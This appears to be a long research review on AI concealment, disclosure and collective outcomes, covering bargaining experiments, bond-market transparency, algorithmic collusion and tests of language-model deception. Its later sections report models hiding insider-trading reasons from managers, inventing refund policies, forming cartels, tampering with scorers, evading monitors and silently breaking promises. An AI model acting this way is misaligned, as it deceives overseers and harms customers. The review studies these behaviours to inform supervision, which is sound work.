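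The penalty readily reappears when people have to divide something with an identifiable AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over 12 points. Any two players could settle the division, with or without the third, and the points lost value over time. The screen described each opponent as human or AI, but every player was human.

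In mixed groups, players presented as AI earned about 18 per cent less than those presented as human (£0.73 a round against £0.88). They were left out of slightly more deals, but most of the gap came from worse terms when they were included. When players presented as human faced one opponent of each kind, their opening offers averaged 3.3 points for the "human" and 2.4 for the "AI". This changed little over ten rounds. It also made little difference whether the instructions described the AI as independent or as bargaining for a person.

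Those figures measure the loss to the labelled player, but the relevant measure for a system with a collective goal is the group's total. The two kinds of mixed group were about equally common, so the average across them was roughly £0.80 a round, almost the same as the £0.805 in groups where everyone appeared human. The label mainly moved money from one player to another. An agent bargaining for one client would therefore gain from hiding what it is, but a system rewarded for the group's total would gain almost nothing. Some loss in the total is still possible, because groups in which all three players appeared as AI averaged about 5 per cent less than all-human groups.

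### What separates the results

The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (October 2026) describes the "machine penalty" as a recurrent finding whose size depends on behaviour, organisation and institutions. A larger synthesis, *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), helps show where the penalty appears. It combined 146 studies in which machine and human partners performed equally well. It expressed each gap between responses to machines and to humans in standard deviations, a measure of how much people typically differ.

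| Type of behaviour | Gap when the partner is a machine |
|---|---|
| Helping or giving to the partner | −0.65 |
| Moral engagement, such as feeling guilt | −0.38 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | −0.09 (not statistically significant) |
| Trusting the partner in practice | −0.02 (not statistically significant) |

People give less to a machine than to a person when giving is a pure gift, but they treat the two much the same when their own payoff depends on what the partner does next. This fits an earlier finding, cited by Anwar and Georgalos, that people expect an AI to be as cooperative as a human but feel less guilty about exploiting it. Messages and repeated play give people selfish reasons to cooperate, and those reasons can be as strong with a machine as with a human. However, the figure for giving is based on only nine studies, and all 146 studies appeared before 2025, so few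 involve anything like today's models.

The explanation doesn't cover every case, because the 2019 game was strategic and repeated and still produced a penalty. A small experiment in *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also produced one. In it, 30 people played 50 rounds against each of three opponents. They believed that one was a person, one a rule-based program and one a language model, but all three were the same GPT-4 Turbo agent. The declared identity affected most measures of cooperation. The experiment is weak evidence about current systems because it had so few participants and used a model from 2024, but unlike Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, it separates the effect of the label from the effect of the opponent's behaviour.

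Disclosure can also help a machine that behaves well. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) let people choose between human and AI partners after exchanging messages. The bots were more generous than the humans, but when the researchers hid which players were bots, people did not choose them more often and credited humans with the bots' good conduct. When the bots were labelled, people avoided them in the first few rounds and then came to prefer them. A system trained to get quick results could judge disclosure by those first rounds and wrongly conclude that it hurts the bots.

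### Software that steers a whole group

In the experiments described so far, the machine is one player among others, but a few studies give software a role closer to that of the fuel exchange. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, placed 4,000 people in 230 networks of 20 positions each. Some networks also contained three bots. Each player chose a colour and saw only their neighbours' choices. The group succeeded when no two neighbours had the same colour.

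Such a group can get stuck when two neighbours' colours clash and they cannot fix the clash alone, while everyone around them has no reason to change colour. A bot that sometimes picks a colour at random disturbs those other players, and the group may then find a solution. Bots with a little randomness, placed at the centre of the network, cut the median time to a solution by 55.6 per cent.

The bots improved the collective result by making what looked like mistakes. The study's main comparisons varied the bots' randomness and position, so they do not show whether players would have tolerated these moves if a message had explained them. Some might have waited for the bot to change back, which would have spoiled the effect, while others might have cooperated with it deliberately.

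Researchers at Google DeepMind have gone further and trained AI planners that set a group's rules. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work. In one study, four players contributed to a common fund and a planner decided how to divide it. One player received 10 coins a round and the others as few as 2. As in the pool game described earlier, the researchers trained the planner on simulated players that imitated humans, but this time rewarded it for winning those players' votes. They then tested it with new people, who played under two sets of rules and voted for the one they preferred.

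The planner learned to pay people according to the share of their coins they had given, and to withhold money from those who gave little. It won more votes than the researchers' own rules or human planners. The planner was rewarded for being popular with the people affected, which gives them some protection against a planner that raises the total at their expense. But players can vote only on what they notice, so if the planner had also been able to change things they couldn't see, their votes would not have reflected those changes.

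In another version, where all players started with equal sums, the planner paid contributors more than a proportional rule would have. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest that it did so because players did not know the rule and had to discover that contributing was profitable. Announcing the rule might have had the same effect. The researchers also gave one planner no memory so that its policy would be easier to describe, and it was still popular. In the pool game, players did well under a simple rule that the researchers explained to them. These are small games, but no planner's success in them visibly depended on secrecy.

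### Announcing the intervention

Studies of nudges come closest to testing what happens when people are told about the intervention itself. A nudge steers people by changing how options are presented, without banning any of them or changing their prices much. The usual example is a default, the option that applies unless someone picks another. Critics have long suspected that defaults work only because people do not notice them.

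Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, asked people to complete a hypothetical form about the medical care they would want if they became too ill to say. The form had a default. The researchers told some people about the default before they chose. They told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The default still influenced people's choices. Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018), in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, used a default to raise contributions to cutting carbon emissions. Telling people about its likely influence, its purpose or both did not significantly weaken its effect.

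These results are evidence against the assumption that every hidden influence fails once people know about it, but they don't extend to every intervention. People who learn that a form has a default have no strong reason to want different medical care, whereas drivers who learned that the fuel exchange was releasing fuel from its reserve would start hoarding.

### What these designs leave out

Nearly all the experiments with AI partners tell participants what the partner is, but few tell them what it did. In the group study by Mutzner and colleagues, for example, players learned that the fourth member was an AI, but never whether it was giving everything or nothing. A person can likewise know that software runs the fuel exchange without knowing that it has been emptying the reserve. Evidence that people accept software running the exchange is weak evidence of how they would react to learning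 about the reserve.

The stakes in these experiments were also small. Anwar and Georgalos paid participants £14.89 on average, including £5 for turning up, and the largest possible bonus in the bargaining study was £3.06. In the group study, each player would have earned £1 if everyone had cooperated fully for all ten rounds, and 67p if nobody had contributed. People may not bother to distinguish between a human and a machine when they have only 33p to gain. If their savings or heating depended on the outcome, they might distinguish sharply, or they might ignore the label and look only at results.

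These experiments also don't show what happens to cooperation when people discover partway through that someone has misled them and must keep dealing with the same system. Godazgar and colleagues, for example, told their players only at the end that no AI had taken part. Any assessment of whether concealment is worthwhile should include the harm from such a discovery, because leaving it out makes concealment look better than it is.

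An experiment to fill this gap would not be hard to design. Researchers could run the same planner in many groups and give it one action that players cannot see. After each round, they could tell some groups what the planner had done and why, and tell others nothing. They could tell a third set only that the planner sometimes acts unseen, which would separate the effect of hiding particular actions from the effect of hiding that the planner takes such actions at all. If the fully informed groups did as well as the others, a planner rewarded for the group's total payoff would gain nothing by hiding its actions.

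## Secrecy and disclosure in markets run by algorithms

The people in the cooperation experiments rarely had more than a few pounds at stake, whereas trading firms can lose large sums when others learn what they hold. Regulators have also changed several times how soon trades become public. Financial markets therefore offer some of the best measurements of the effects of disclosure, and software now carries out much of the trading in them.

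### How an algorithmic market maker sets prices

A market maker continuously offers to buy and to sell, and earns the difference between the two prices. Its main risk is that more people sell to it than buy from it, leaving it with inventory that may lose value. *High-frequency trading in a limit order book* (Avellaneda and Stoikov, 2008) derives a rule for managing that risk. *Toward Black Scholes for Prediction Markets* (2025) adapts the rule to markets where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens.

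The rule starts with what the stock is worth to this particular trader:

private valuation = s − q × γ × V

Here s is the market price, q is the inventory, γ is the trader's risk aversion, and V is the remaining variance, a measure of how far the price is likely to move before trading ends. With a price of 100, an inventory of 10, risk aversion of 0.1 and remaining variance of 0.5, the valuation is 100 − 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 99.5.

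The discount arises because each extra unit adds more risk than the last. In the model, holding q units has a risk cost of ½ × γ × q² × V, which is 2.5 for ten units and 3.025 for eleven. An eleventh unit is therefore worth 100 − 0.525 = 99.475 to the trader. By the same calculation, it would sell the tenth for 99.525. The private valuation is halfway between these two prices.

The program then places its two quotes at equal distances from 99.5. The gap between them depends on risk and on how quickly orders become less frequent as quotes move away from the market price. With the rate of decline Avellaneda and Stoikov used in their simulations, the gap is 1.34, so the program offers to buy at 98.83 and sell at 100.17. With no inventory, it would quote 99.33 and 100.67. The lower quotes make its next trade about four and a half times as likely to be a sale as a purchase, so the inventory tends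 to shrink.

### Why traders hide their positions

Those quotes reveal information about the dealer's inventory. *Performative Market Making* (2025) explains that a dealer with excess stock posts a lower selling price. A rival who knew the program's settings and could identify its quotes could calculate from the half-point discount that its inventory was exactly 10. Many exchanges make this harder by not disclosing who posted each quote.

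Suppose the dealer has just bought those 10 units from a pension fund. If rivals find out, they can sell first, push the market price down to 99 and wait for the dealer to sell to them cheaply. The fall costs the dealer 10, and the rule now values the stock at 98.5. A dealer who expects this will pay the fund less, so secrecy can benefit the fund as well as the dealer.

This is the main argument for two lawful kinds of concealment. Many exchanges accept hidden orders, which do not appear in the public list of bids and offers, and regulators let dealers delay publishing large trades. SUERF's *The interplay of transparency and market liquidity for government bonds* describes how EU rules called for publication "as close to real time as possible" but let national authorities defer it for large trades. Since 4 May 2026, a decision announced by the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), has let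 dealers withhold the volume of medium-sized trades in some liquid government bonds until the end of the day. These details are kept secret, but the rules that allow this are public and each delay has an end.

The people who ask for longer delays in publishing trades also profit from them. AFME, a trade association for banks in Europe, warned that publishing large trades or trades in rarely traded assets too soon could seriously reduce liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price. Regulators have since changed reporting times often enough to make that warning testable.

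### What faster reporting did

The cleanest test of disclosure comes from municipal bonds, which American cities and states issue. In 2005 a new system cut the delay in reporting trades from a day to 15 minutes. Chalmers, Liu and Wang (2021) found in *The Difference a Day Makes* that trading costs then fell, volume rose for both popular and rarely traded bonds, and dealers committed more capital. Costs fell by an average of 14 per cent, or about $30 on a $10,000 trade, according to the university summary *Faster disclosure under RTRS delivering transparency that helps muni market stakeholders* (2020). The researchers compared municipal bonds with corporate bonds whose reporting rules had not changed in the same way, so a general improvement in bond markets is unlikely to explain the fall in costs.

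The evidence on US corporate bonds is more mixed. In 2002 regulators began publishing trades in these bonds, one group at a time. Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman (2006), in *Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds*, estimated that large investors' trading costs fell by about half on bonds whose trades were published and by 20 per cent on the others. Published prices probably helped investors judge what similar bonds were worth. Large dealers also lost market share.

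Asquith, Covert and Pathak estimate in *The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design* that the total saving was about $600 million a year. But they found that trading activity in high-yield bonds, those of riskier companies, fell by 71.1 per cent while costs fell by 22.9 per cent. An earlier version of the study, summarised in NBER's *The Impact of Greater Transparency in Financial Markets*, put the drop in trading at 41.3 per cent for the last group of bonds. Both drops are large, and if the trades that disappeared were the expensive ones, average costs would have fallen even if nobody got a better deal.

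Evidence from German government bonds suggests that secrecy matters most in trading between dealers. EU rules that took effect in 2018 made dealers publish their quotes and trades. Lucke (2026), in *Transparency and dealer behavior*, found that liquidity improved overall, especially in parts of the market that had been opaque. But the gap between buying and selling prices widened on the platform where dealers trade with one another. This fits the inventory argument, because other dealers are best able to exploit a known position.

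Publishing trades can also make prices less informative, since traders who do costly research lose some of their advantage when others can copy them. *The Effects of Transparency on OTC Market making* (2021) reports that the extra interest investors demanded on a bond predicted default less well once its trades were public. But delay also distorts prices. *When Delayed Spotting Meets Delayed Reporting* (Shin, Zhou and Zhu, 2025) examines corporate bond trades in which the parties agree on part of the price early and complete the deal later. These trades went through at stale prices, 0.19 per cent away from those of comparable trades, and biased the closing prices that index providers publish.

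On balance, faster reporting made trading cheaper for customers, and the losses were concentrated in risky bonds and in trading between dealers. This supports short delays for large trades more than it supports general secrecy. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission approved a one-minute reporting limit for many bond trades, but it has since restored the 15-minute limit. This reversal does not show that secrecy is valuable. For municipal bonds, FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves MSRB Reversion to 15-Minute Trade Reporting Standard* attributes it to dealers' concerns about feasibility and cost, particularly for small firms.

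### A simulated market with delayed information

Real reforms try only one or two reporting delays, but Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and colleagues at JP Morgan simulated many in *Transparency as Delayed Observability in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024). Their simulated stock market had 24 simple background traders and two programs that learned by trial and error: a market maker, which had to quote both buy and sell prices, and a principal trader, which could buy, sell or wait. Everyone saw current quotes at once, but the prices and volumes of completed trades appeared only after a delay of between 0 and 390 minutes, the length of the trading day.

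Longer delays generally raised the market maker's profit and lowered the principal trader's. The principal trader could act on fresh news of trades, while the market maker had to keep quoting prices. Welfare was highest at a delay of 300 minutes, and Dwarakanath and colleagues concluded that partial transparency was best.

The result depends heavily on the definition of welfare, which was the average profit of the two learning programs multiplied by a measure of how equal those profits were. One of the two versions of this definition is the square root of the two profits multiplied together, so profits of 90 and 10 score 30, while two profits of 50 score 50. Both versions exclude the 24 background traders, even though shorter delays narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, which those traders pay, and much of the two programs' profit must have come from them.

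An AI system that ran this market and was rewarded on the same measure would withhold news of trades for five hours. It would have a collective goal, and secrecy would work as measured by its own score. The ordinary traders harmed by the secrecy would not affect that score, just as the hospital fleet did not affect the fuel exchange's score.

### What language models do with each other's private values

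A delay changes when traders learn something. In the study described earlier, Erdogan and colleagues varied how much traders learned by giving them either rankings or exact values. They ran 30 auction markets, in which each of the six agents had one item to buy or sell.

The six agents each submitted one price at the same moment and could not revise it. The software then matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. Trading stopped at the first pair whose bid was below the asking price.

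| Model | Gains with rankings (% of maximum) | Gains with exact values (% of maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9 | 91.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |

Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and the seller's cost is 40. If they know only the rankings, neither knows what price the other would accept. The buyer might bid 65 and the seller ask for 55, and they trade at 60. If they know the exact figures, the buyer bids 45 because the seller would still profit, and the seller asks for 75 because the buyer could still afford it. They don't trade, and the gain of 40 is lost. Any pairs ranked below them lose their trades as well.

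The agents' prices still matched the right buyers and sellers. If every profitable pair had traded, the gains would have been above 99 per cent of the maximum for every model. The failures came from each side trying to take most of the gain, and they were worst where the possible gain was largest. Exact values lowered total gains for nine of the ten models, all but Gemini 3.7 Flash. All six combinations of models that Erdogan and colleagues tried also did worse with exact values.

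In barter, by contrast, where two agents swapped goods over up to eight messages, exact values helped some models and hurt others. GPT-6 Luna's gains rose from 68.9 to 79.0 per cent of the maximum, while GPT-6 Sol's fell from 97.7 to 90.8. With two goods, a ranking was often enough to find a good swap. With ten goods, exact values raised gains for nine of the ten models because good swaps were harder to find.

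Much of the loss probably came from the auction having only one round. In a separate game, two agents who knew each other's limits bargained over one price. Agreements between copies of Claude Opus 5.5 were nearly equal when the agents could exchange six messages, but very lopsided when they could exchange only two. An operator that finds disclosure harmful in an auction could therefore try adding a second round before resorting to concealment. The study used low reasoning effort and ran each market only once, so the losses may be larger or smaller in other settings.

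### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Secrecy can also protect traders who harm everyone else. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated programs that were each given an asset's value and traded on that information repeatedly. Large orders move the price and so use up the advantage. The programs all earn more if they all trade cautiously, but each could gain by trading harder than the rest. They still learned to trade cautiously, although nobody told them to and they could not communicate.

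When prices were informative, a trading program could infer from the last price whether all the programs had held back. If the price had moved sharply, they all traded hard for a while, which wiped out the extra profit from holding back and made cheating unattractive.

When random trading made prices too noisy for that, a flaw in learning had much the same effect. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns and mostly picks the action with the highest one. This makes the effects of bad luck last longer than those of good luck. Suppose a program correctly rates a bold order at 10 and a cautious one at 8, and gives each new result a weight of one tenth. Leaving future profits aside, an unlucky loss of 20 cuts the bold order's rating to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. The program then mostly picks the cautious order and seldom tries the bold one, so the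 low rating goes uncorrected. A lucky gain of 40 would lift the bold order's rating to 13, but the program would keep placing bold orders and the rating would drift back to 10.

In both cases, trading became harder for everyone else and prices reflected the asset's value less accurately. Dou and colleagues call both cases collusion. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that collusion means a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves say there was none. His objection to the word is reasonable, and competition law may not cover such conduct because it focuses on agreements. Other traders are still worse off, even if the conduct isn't collusion.

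Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, proposed a test that separates the two mechanisms. They copied a running market, forced one program in the copy to deviate for one period, and compared its rival's behavior in the two markets. In a price-setting game, Q-learning programs responded to a price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the program that had cut first lost money. In a trading game, the rival did not react and deviating was profitable, so nothing was enforcing the programs' caution.

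The same test revealed differences between language models that earned similar profits. Tran and Yu trained a small model to set prices against a rival that copied its last price. It learned to keep prices at the monopoly level but did nothing when a competitor undercut it. When trained against a rival that kept undercutting it, the model learned in some runs to match the cuts closely enough to make them unprofitable. Both versions earned almost full cartel profits when paired with copies of themselves. The agents' written explanations did not reliably predict their behavior either, since most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one.

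Pricing algorithms do not inevitably collude. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025), a simulated market maker whose goal was to minimise its opponent's profit narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) calls the evidence that pricing algorithms raise prices in practice substantial, but notes that most studies cover markets with only two firms, where collusion is easiest.

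Publishing more information to everyone could even make collusion easier. The first of the two mechanisms in Dou and colleagues' market works only when programs can detect from prices whether a rival has traded too aggressively. Instant reports of every trade would let them detect this more reliably.

### Hiding a position and hiding an action

Where disclosure did harm, it gave people or programs information they could use against the trader concerned. Rival dealers could trade ahead of a dealer whose inventory they knew, and the language models could demand more once they knew the other side's limit. A supervisor does neither, and regulators already hold records that the public sees late or never. Lucke used such records to study the German bond market.

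Erdogan and colleagues also tried giving the information to a mediator. In 30 of the barter markets, another copy of the model proposed a swap intended to maximise total gains, and the two traders could only accept or reject it. The mediator did best with exact values and came close to the maximum, while agents bargaining directly in the same markets did better with rankings than with exact values. The comparison covered four models and changed the goal and the rules as well as who had the information.

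An outsider may be unable to tell ordinary trading from an intervention in the price. Suppose an AI system makes a market in fuel contracts and also has orders to keep prices steady. It may hold 10 contracts because customers sold them to it, or because it bought them to prop up the price. Avellaneda and Stoikov's rule gives the same valuation, 99.5, and the same two quotes in both cases. Other traders have no general right to know the inventory, and telling them could cost the system's customers money. A supervisor needs to know which happened, because propping up the price moves money from buyers to sellers and may hide a shortage. None of these studies tested a system that concealed an intervention from its supervisor, so the case for telling the supervisor rests on how disclosure caused harm.

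A list of trades might not be enough for a supervisor either. Tran and Yu's test requires a working copy of the program, the state of the market at a given moment and the random numbers the program would have drawn. When they ran models on their own machines, two untouched copies gave the same answer in 94 to 98 per cent of calls. For models they could reach only through OpenAI's service, the figure was 23 to 45 per cent, which makes a small reaction much harder to detect. A supervisor that can run the system on its own machines is therefore much better able to check what the system would have done.

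## Tests of whether language models hide what they have done, and for whose benefit

Researchers can give a language model a simulated job, record everything it does, and compare the record with what it tells people. Most of these tests look for misconduct that helps the model's employer or raises the model's own score. A few also measure who gains from a deception, which makes them more relevant to benevolent concealment.

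### Hiding misconduct from managers and customers

*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes an early experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4 traded stocks for a simulated firm. The model received an insider tip about a profitable trade and acted on it, despite knowing that management disapproved of insider trading. It consistently hid the real reason for the trade in its reports to its manager, although nobody had told or trained it to deceive. It kept up the deception even when asked directly about the insider trade, according to Apollo Research's *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK’s AI Safety Summit*.

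GPT-4 hid its reason for the trade but not the trade itself. The fuel exchange could likewise correctly report a release of 5 units but attribute it to a routine pump test. A list of interventions would not expose the false explanation, so a supervisor also needs to know what information the system had when it acted.

Scheurer and colleagues repeated the test with different instructions, levels of pressure and risks of getting caught. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the experiment is more useful as a design for new tests than as evidence about current systems.

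Newer agents have deceived people when given only a profit target. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes an experiment in which Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School had 20 models run a vending machine business for a simulated year. Each agent started with $500 and a small stock of snacks, and had to find suppliers, set prices and handle complaints. The researchers neither told the agents to act illegally or unethically nor forbade it.

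Agents refused refunds by calling defects normal variation, and invented company policies to avoid processing returns. When four agents shared a market and could email each other, three formed a price-fixing cartel, which fell apart when one discovered that another was undercutting the agreed prices. Soltes concluded from this behaviour that the agents had acted deliberately to increase profit. In a later vending simulation, Claude Opus 5 set a record while making up supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

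This was ordinary dishonesty for gain, and it left customers worse off. It is still relevant to benevolent concealment because the researchers assigned the profit target. An agent that invents a policy to meet one assigned target might do the same to meet another, such as keeping the number of unfilled fuel orders low.

How often agents misbehave varies widely between models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that includes how often 20 models cheated in 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the task and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Rates also differ between models from the same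 developer, as Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0 per cent.

These rates count cheating whether or not the agent hid it. But one of Faisal's examples closely resembles an unreported intervention in a shared resource. An agent assigned to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

Asking a model what it did is not a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models AISI tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

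Serious deception seems much rarer in everyday work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote software. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent of them and evaded a monitor about as often. Some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the research organisation METR, has 44 entries in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. The list includes only incidents that somebody noticed, so it cannot show how often concealment succeeds.

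### Who gains when a model breaks its word

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts broken promises by their effects. The researchers tested nine models from six developers in six games, with groups of three to five players. They told each model the rules and what it and the other players had publicly announced they planned to do. The model then chose its real action in private. The researchers went through every possible combination of announcements, so they knew in advance when each kind of lie was possible.

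| Kind of lie | Effect on the model's own payoff | Effect on the group | How often models told it when they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Better | Better or unchanged | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Better | Worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Worse or unchanged | Better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Worse or unchanged | Worse or unchanged | 19.3% |

In one game, three fishers share a lake and may each catch up to five fish. If they catch more than nine in total, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. Suppose the model has announced a catch of two and the others have announced four each. If everyone keeps their word, the total is ten and the lake collapses. If the model catches one fish instead, it saves the lake and keeps that fish, so its announcement was a win-win lie. If it catches none, it saves the lake but gets nothing, so its announcement was an altruistic lie.

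Overall, models broke their promises in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. Averages for individual models ranged from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, and group size made little difference.

Altruistic lies come closest to benevolent concealment. In most of them, the model caught fewer fish in the fishing game than it had announced. But these lies involved less sacrifice than the name suggests. A lie could save the lake only if keeping the promise would have destroyed it, in which case the model would have got nothing. The model gave up only the extra fish it could have caught while still saving the lake, which was never more than four.

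A game about splitting a restaurant bill is a better test of sacrifice. If three diners all order the expensive dish, each ends up with 2 points after paying. If one switches to the cheap dish, that diner falls to −1 and the other two rise to 4, which raises the total from 6 to 7. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B always switched to the cheap dish after announcing the expensive one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the three GPT-5 models never did. The GPT-5 models also ordered the expensive dish every time they had announced the cheap one.

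"Win-win" is also a generous name, because the group need not gain anything. In another game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, and each player loses points for their own effort. If the others have announced an effort of 1 and the model has announced 5, it can drop to 1 and save 8 points. The lowest effort is still 1, so the others lose nothing and the lie counts as win-win. The 72.9 per cent is therefore not a rate of lying for the group's benefit.

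The test also makes breaking a promise unusually easy. The researchers assigned the promises, so the models had not chosen to make them. The instructions told each model to maximise its own payout, and in many scenarios the only way to do that was to break the promise. The other players existed only as announcements in the prompt, so no other agent acted on a false announcement. Shi and colleagues argue that models which break assigned promises would probably break their own as well. That is plausible, but models might also feel less bound by a promise someone else made for them, and the experiment cannot show which is true.

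### Broken promises that the model does not mention

Shi and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.1, read the explanations that the models gave for 20,428 broken promises. They concluded that most models break promises without stating any awareness of doing so. Their counts support a weaker claim. In 49.6 per cent of cases the explanation never mentioned the announcement, and in another 4.3 per cent it mentioned it but not that the model had departed from it. Two small models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, gave nearly half of the explanations that never mentioned the announcement. Without them, the share falls from 49.6 to 37.5 per cent.

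The instructions also asked for only brief reasoning, so a model might have detected the broken promise without mentioning it. Even so, a supervisor who searches a system's explanations for words like "hide" or "deceive" would miss many of these cases, because a system can learn to leave something out without ever describing this as secrecy, as with the fuel exchange's bulletin.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B were the two models most likely to mention an announced promise when they broke it, but both broke their promises at exactly the average rate.

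Language models may be more honest when they have time to reason. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, gave models everyday dilemmas in which being honest meant giving something up. In one, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost that person a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. When the models had to answer at once, they favoured honesty about 80 per cent of the time. They favoured it more often when they reasoned first, and longer reasoning generally strengthened the effect. People, by contrast, tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate.

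The content of the reasoning does not fully explain this. Another model read the reasoning up to the point where it revealed the decision, then tried to predict that decision. It correctly predicted 97 per cent of the honest recommendations but only 53 per cent of the deceptive ones, which is close to chance. Deceptive recommendations also often became honest when the researchers reworded the question or ran it again. Yuan and colleagues suggest that honesty is the more stable state for these models, so almost any long train of thought tends to lead back to it.

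This is encouraging, but the experiment measured what models recommended, not what they did. The dishonest option in these examples also mainly benefited the liar. When silence protects other people, as in the fuel shortage, longer reasoning might produce better arguments for silence.

Operators also have a reason to limit reasoning, because it costs money. Soltes and Jung charged their vending agents for the text they generated while thinking. The agents responded by thinking less, and went from weighing refund requests carefully to dismissing most of them, often without reviewing them.

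### Deception around a shared resource

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) studied deception in a longer game. Twenty copies of GPT-5-mini built up industry and armies, attacked their neighbours and drew on a shared natural environment. If it ran out, everyone lost. Each turn the agents could announce whom they would attack next, if anyone, and the researchers compared these announcements with the agents' actions.

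The agents' announcements were false in 44 per cent of cases without permission to lie and in 65 per cent with explicit permission. Some of the false announcements may have been honest changes of plan, because the situation could change before the next turn. In most of them, the agent either made a threat it did not carry out or named one target and attacked another. In at most about 2 per cent of all announcements, the agent promised peace and then attacked.

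More of the environment survived when the agents were allowed to lie. The share rose from 40 to 46 per cent when they had no record of their neighbours' past honesty, and from 54 to 61 per cent when they had one. The experiment does not show that any agent lied to protect the environment. The agents were competing, and they also attacked each other more when they could lie. But a training process that rewarded them for preserving the environment could reinforce the lying, whatever had motivated it.

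In some runs, the researchers also told agents how much of the environment remained. When it had started out plentiful, agents given this information preserved 57 per cent of it, compared with 73 per cent without the information. The paper's abstract describes this kind of information as protective, but these results show the opposite. The size of the effect is uncertain because the test used only one model and five runs in each condition. Still, an operator scored on conservation would have had a reason not to tell agents that plenty remained.

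### Leaders with a duty to the group

In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) gave some models a collective goal and power over others. Groups of five agents played 4,320 games of 15 rounds each. Each agent received 10 points a round and could put some of them into a common fund. In the middle version of the game, each point in the fund returned half a point to every member. The group would earn 50 points a round if nobody contributed and 125 if everyone contributed everything.

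One agent was the leader and could fine the others. The researchers told all agents to maximise their own payoff. They also told some leaders to maximise the group's earnings, and others to put the group first if the two goals conflicted. In some games, members could offer the leader points. In some of those games, the researchers replaced one member with a program that contributed nothing and offered the leader 1 point each round.

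In half of the games, everyone could see a history of contributions, offers to the leader, the leader's responses, and fines. The table shows how this disclosure affected group earnings when the leader had instructions to put the group first.

| Model | No payments possible | Members could pay the leader | One free rider paid the leader every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1% | −2% | −3.5% |
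| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +7% | +9% | −9% |

In the two columns with payments, only the Claude Haiku figures are statistically significant. Leaders with other instructions did no better when there was a paying free rider, and disclosure lowered their groups' earnings by 4.5 to 15.2 per cent.

Disclosure did most harm when it revealed something discouraging. Members who could see the free rider contribute nothing tended to contribute less themselves. In the GPT-5.6 Luna groups, they could also see that payments reduced fines. Without disclosure, leaders told to put the group first fined members who contributed nothing an average of 2.3 points, but only 0.7 if those members had offered a payment. This favouritism continued under disclosure.

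This is fairly good evidence for the second of the four conditions, that disclosure can lower the collective outcome, as it also did in the language-model auctions. If the leader had controlled the history and wanted only to maximise the group's earnings, it would have had a reason to hide the history from members when there was a paying free rider. But the same history exposed the leader's favouritism, so an outsider who saw only that the leader had hidden it could not have told whether the leader was protecting the group or itself.

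The experiment does not show that a leader would make that choice, because the researchers decided when to disclose. They also disclosed contributions and fines together, so it is unclear which discouraged members. As Baltaji and Varshney point out, disclosure gave members no power to hold the leader to account. A supervisor who could replace the leader or exclude the free rider might have used the same information to raise earnings.

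### Intervening secretly or openly

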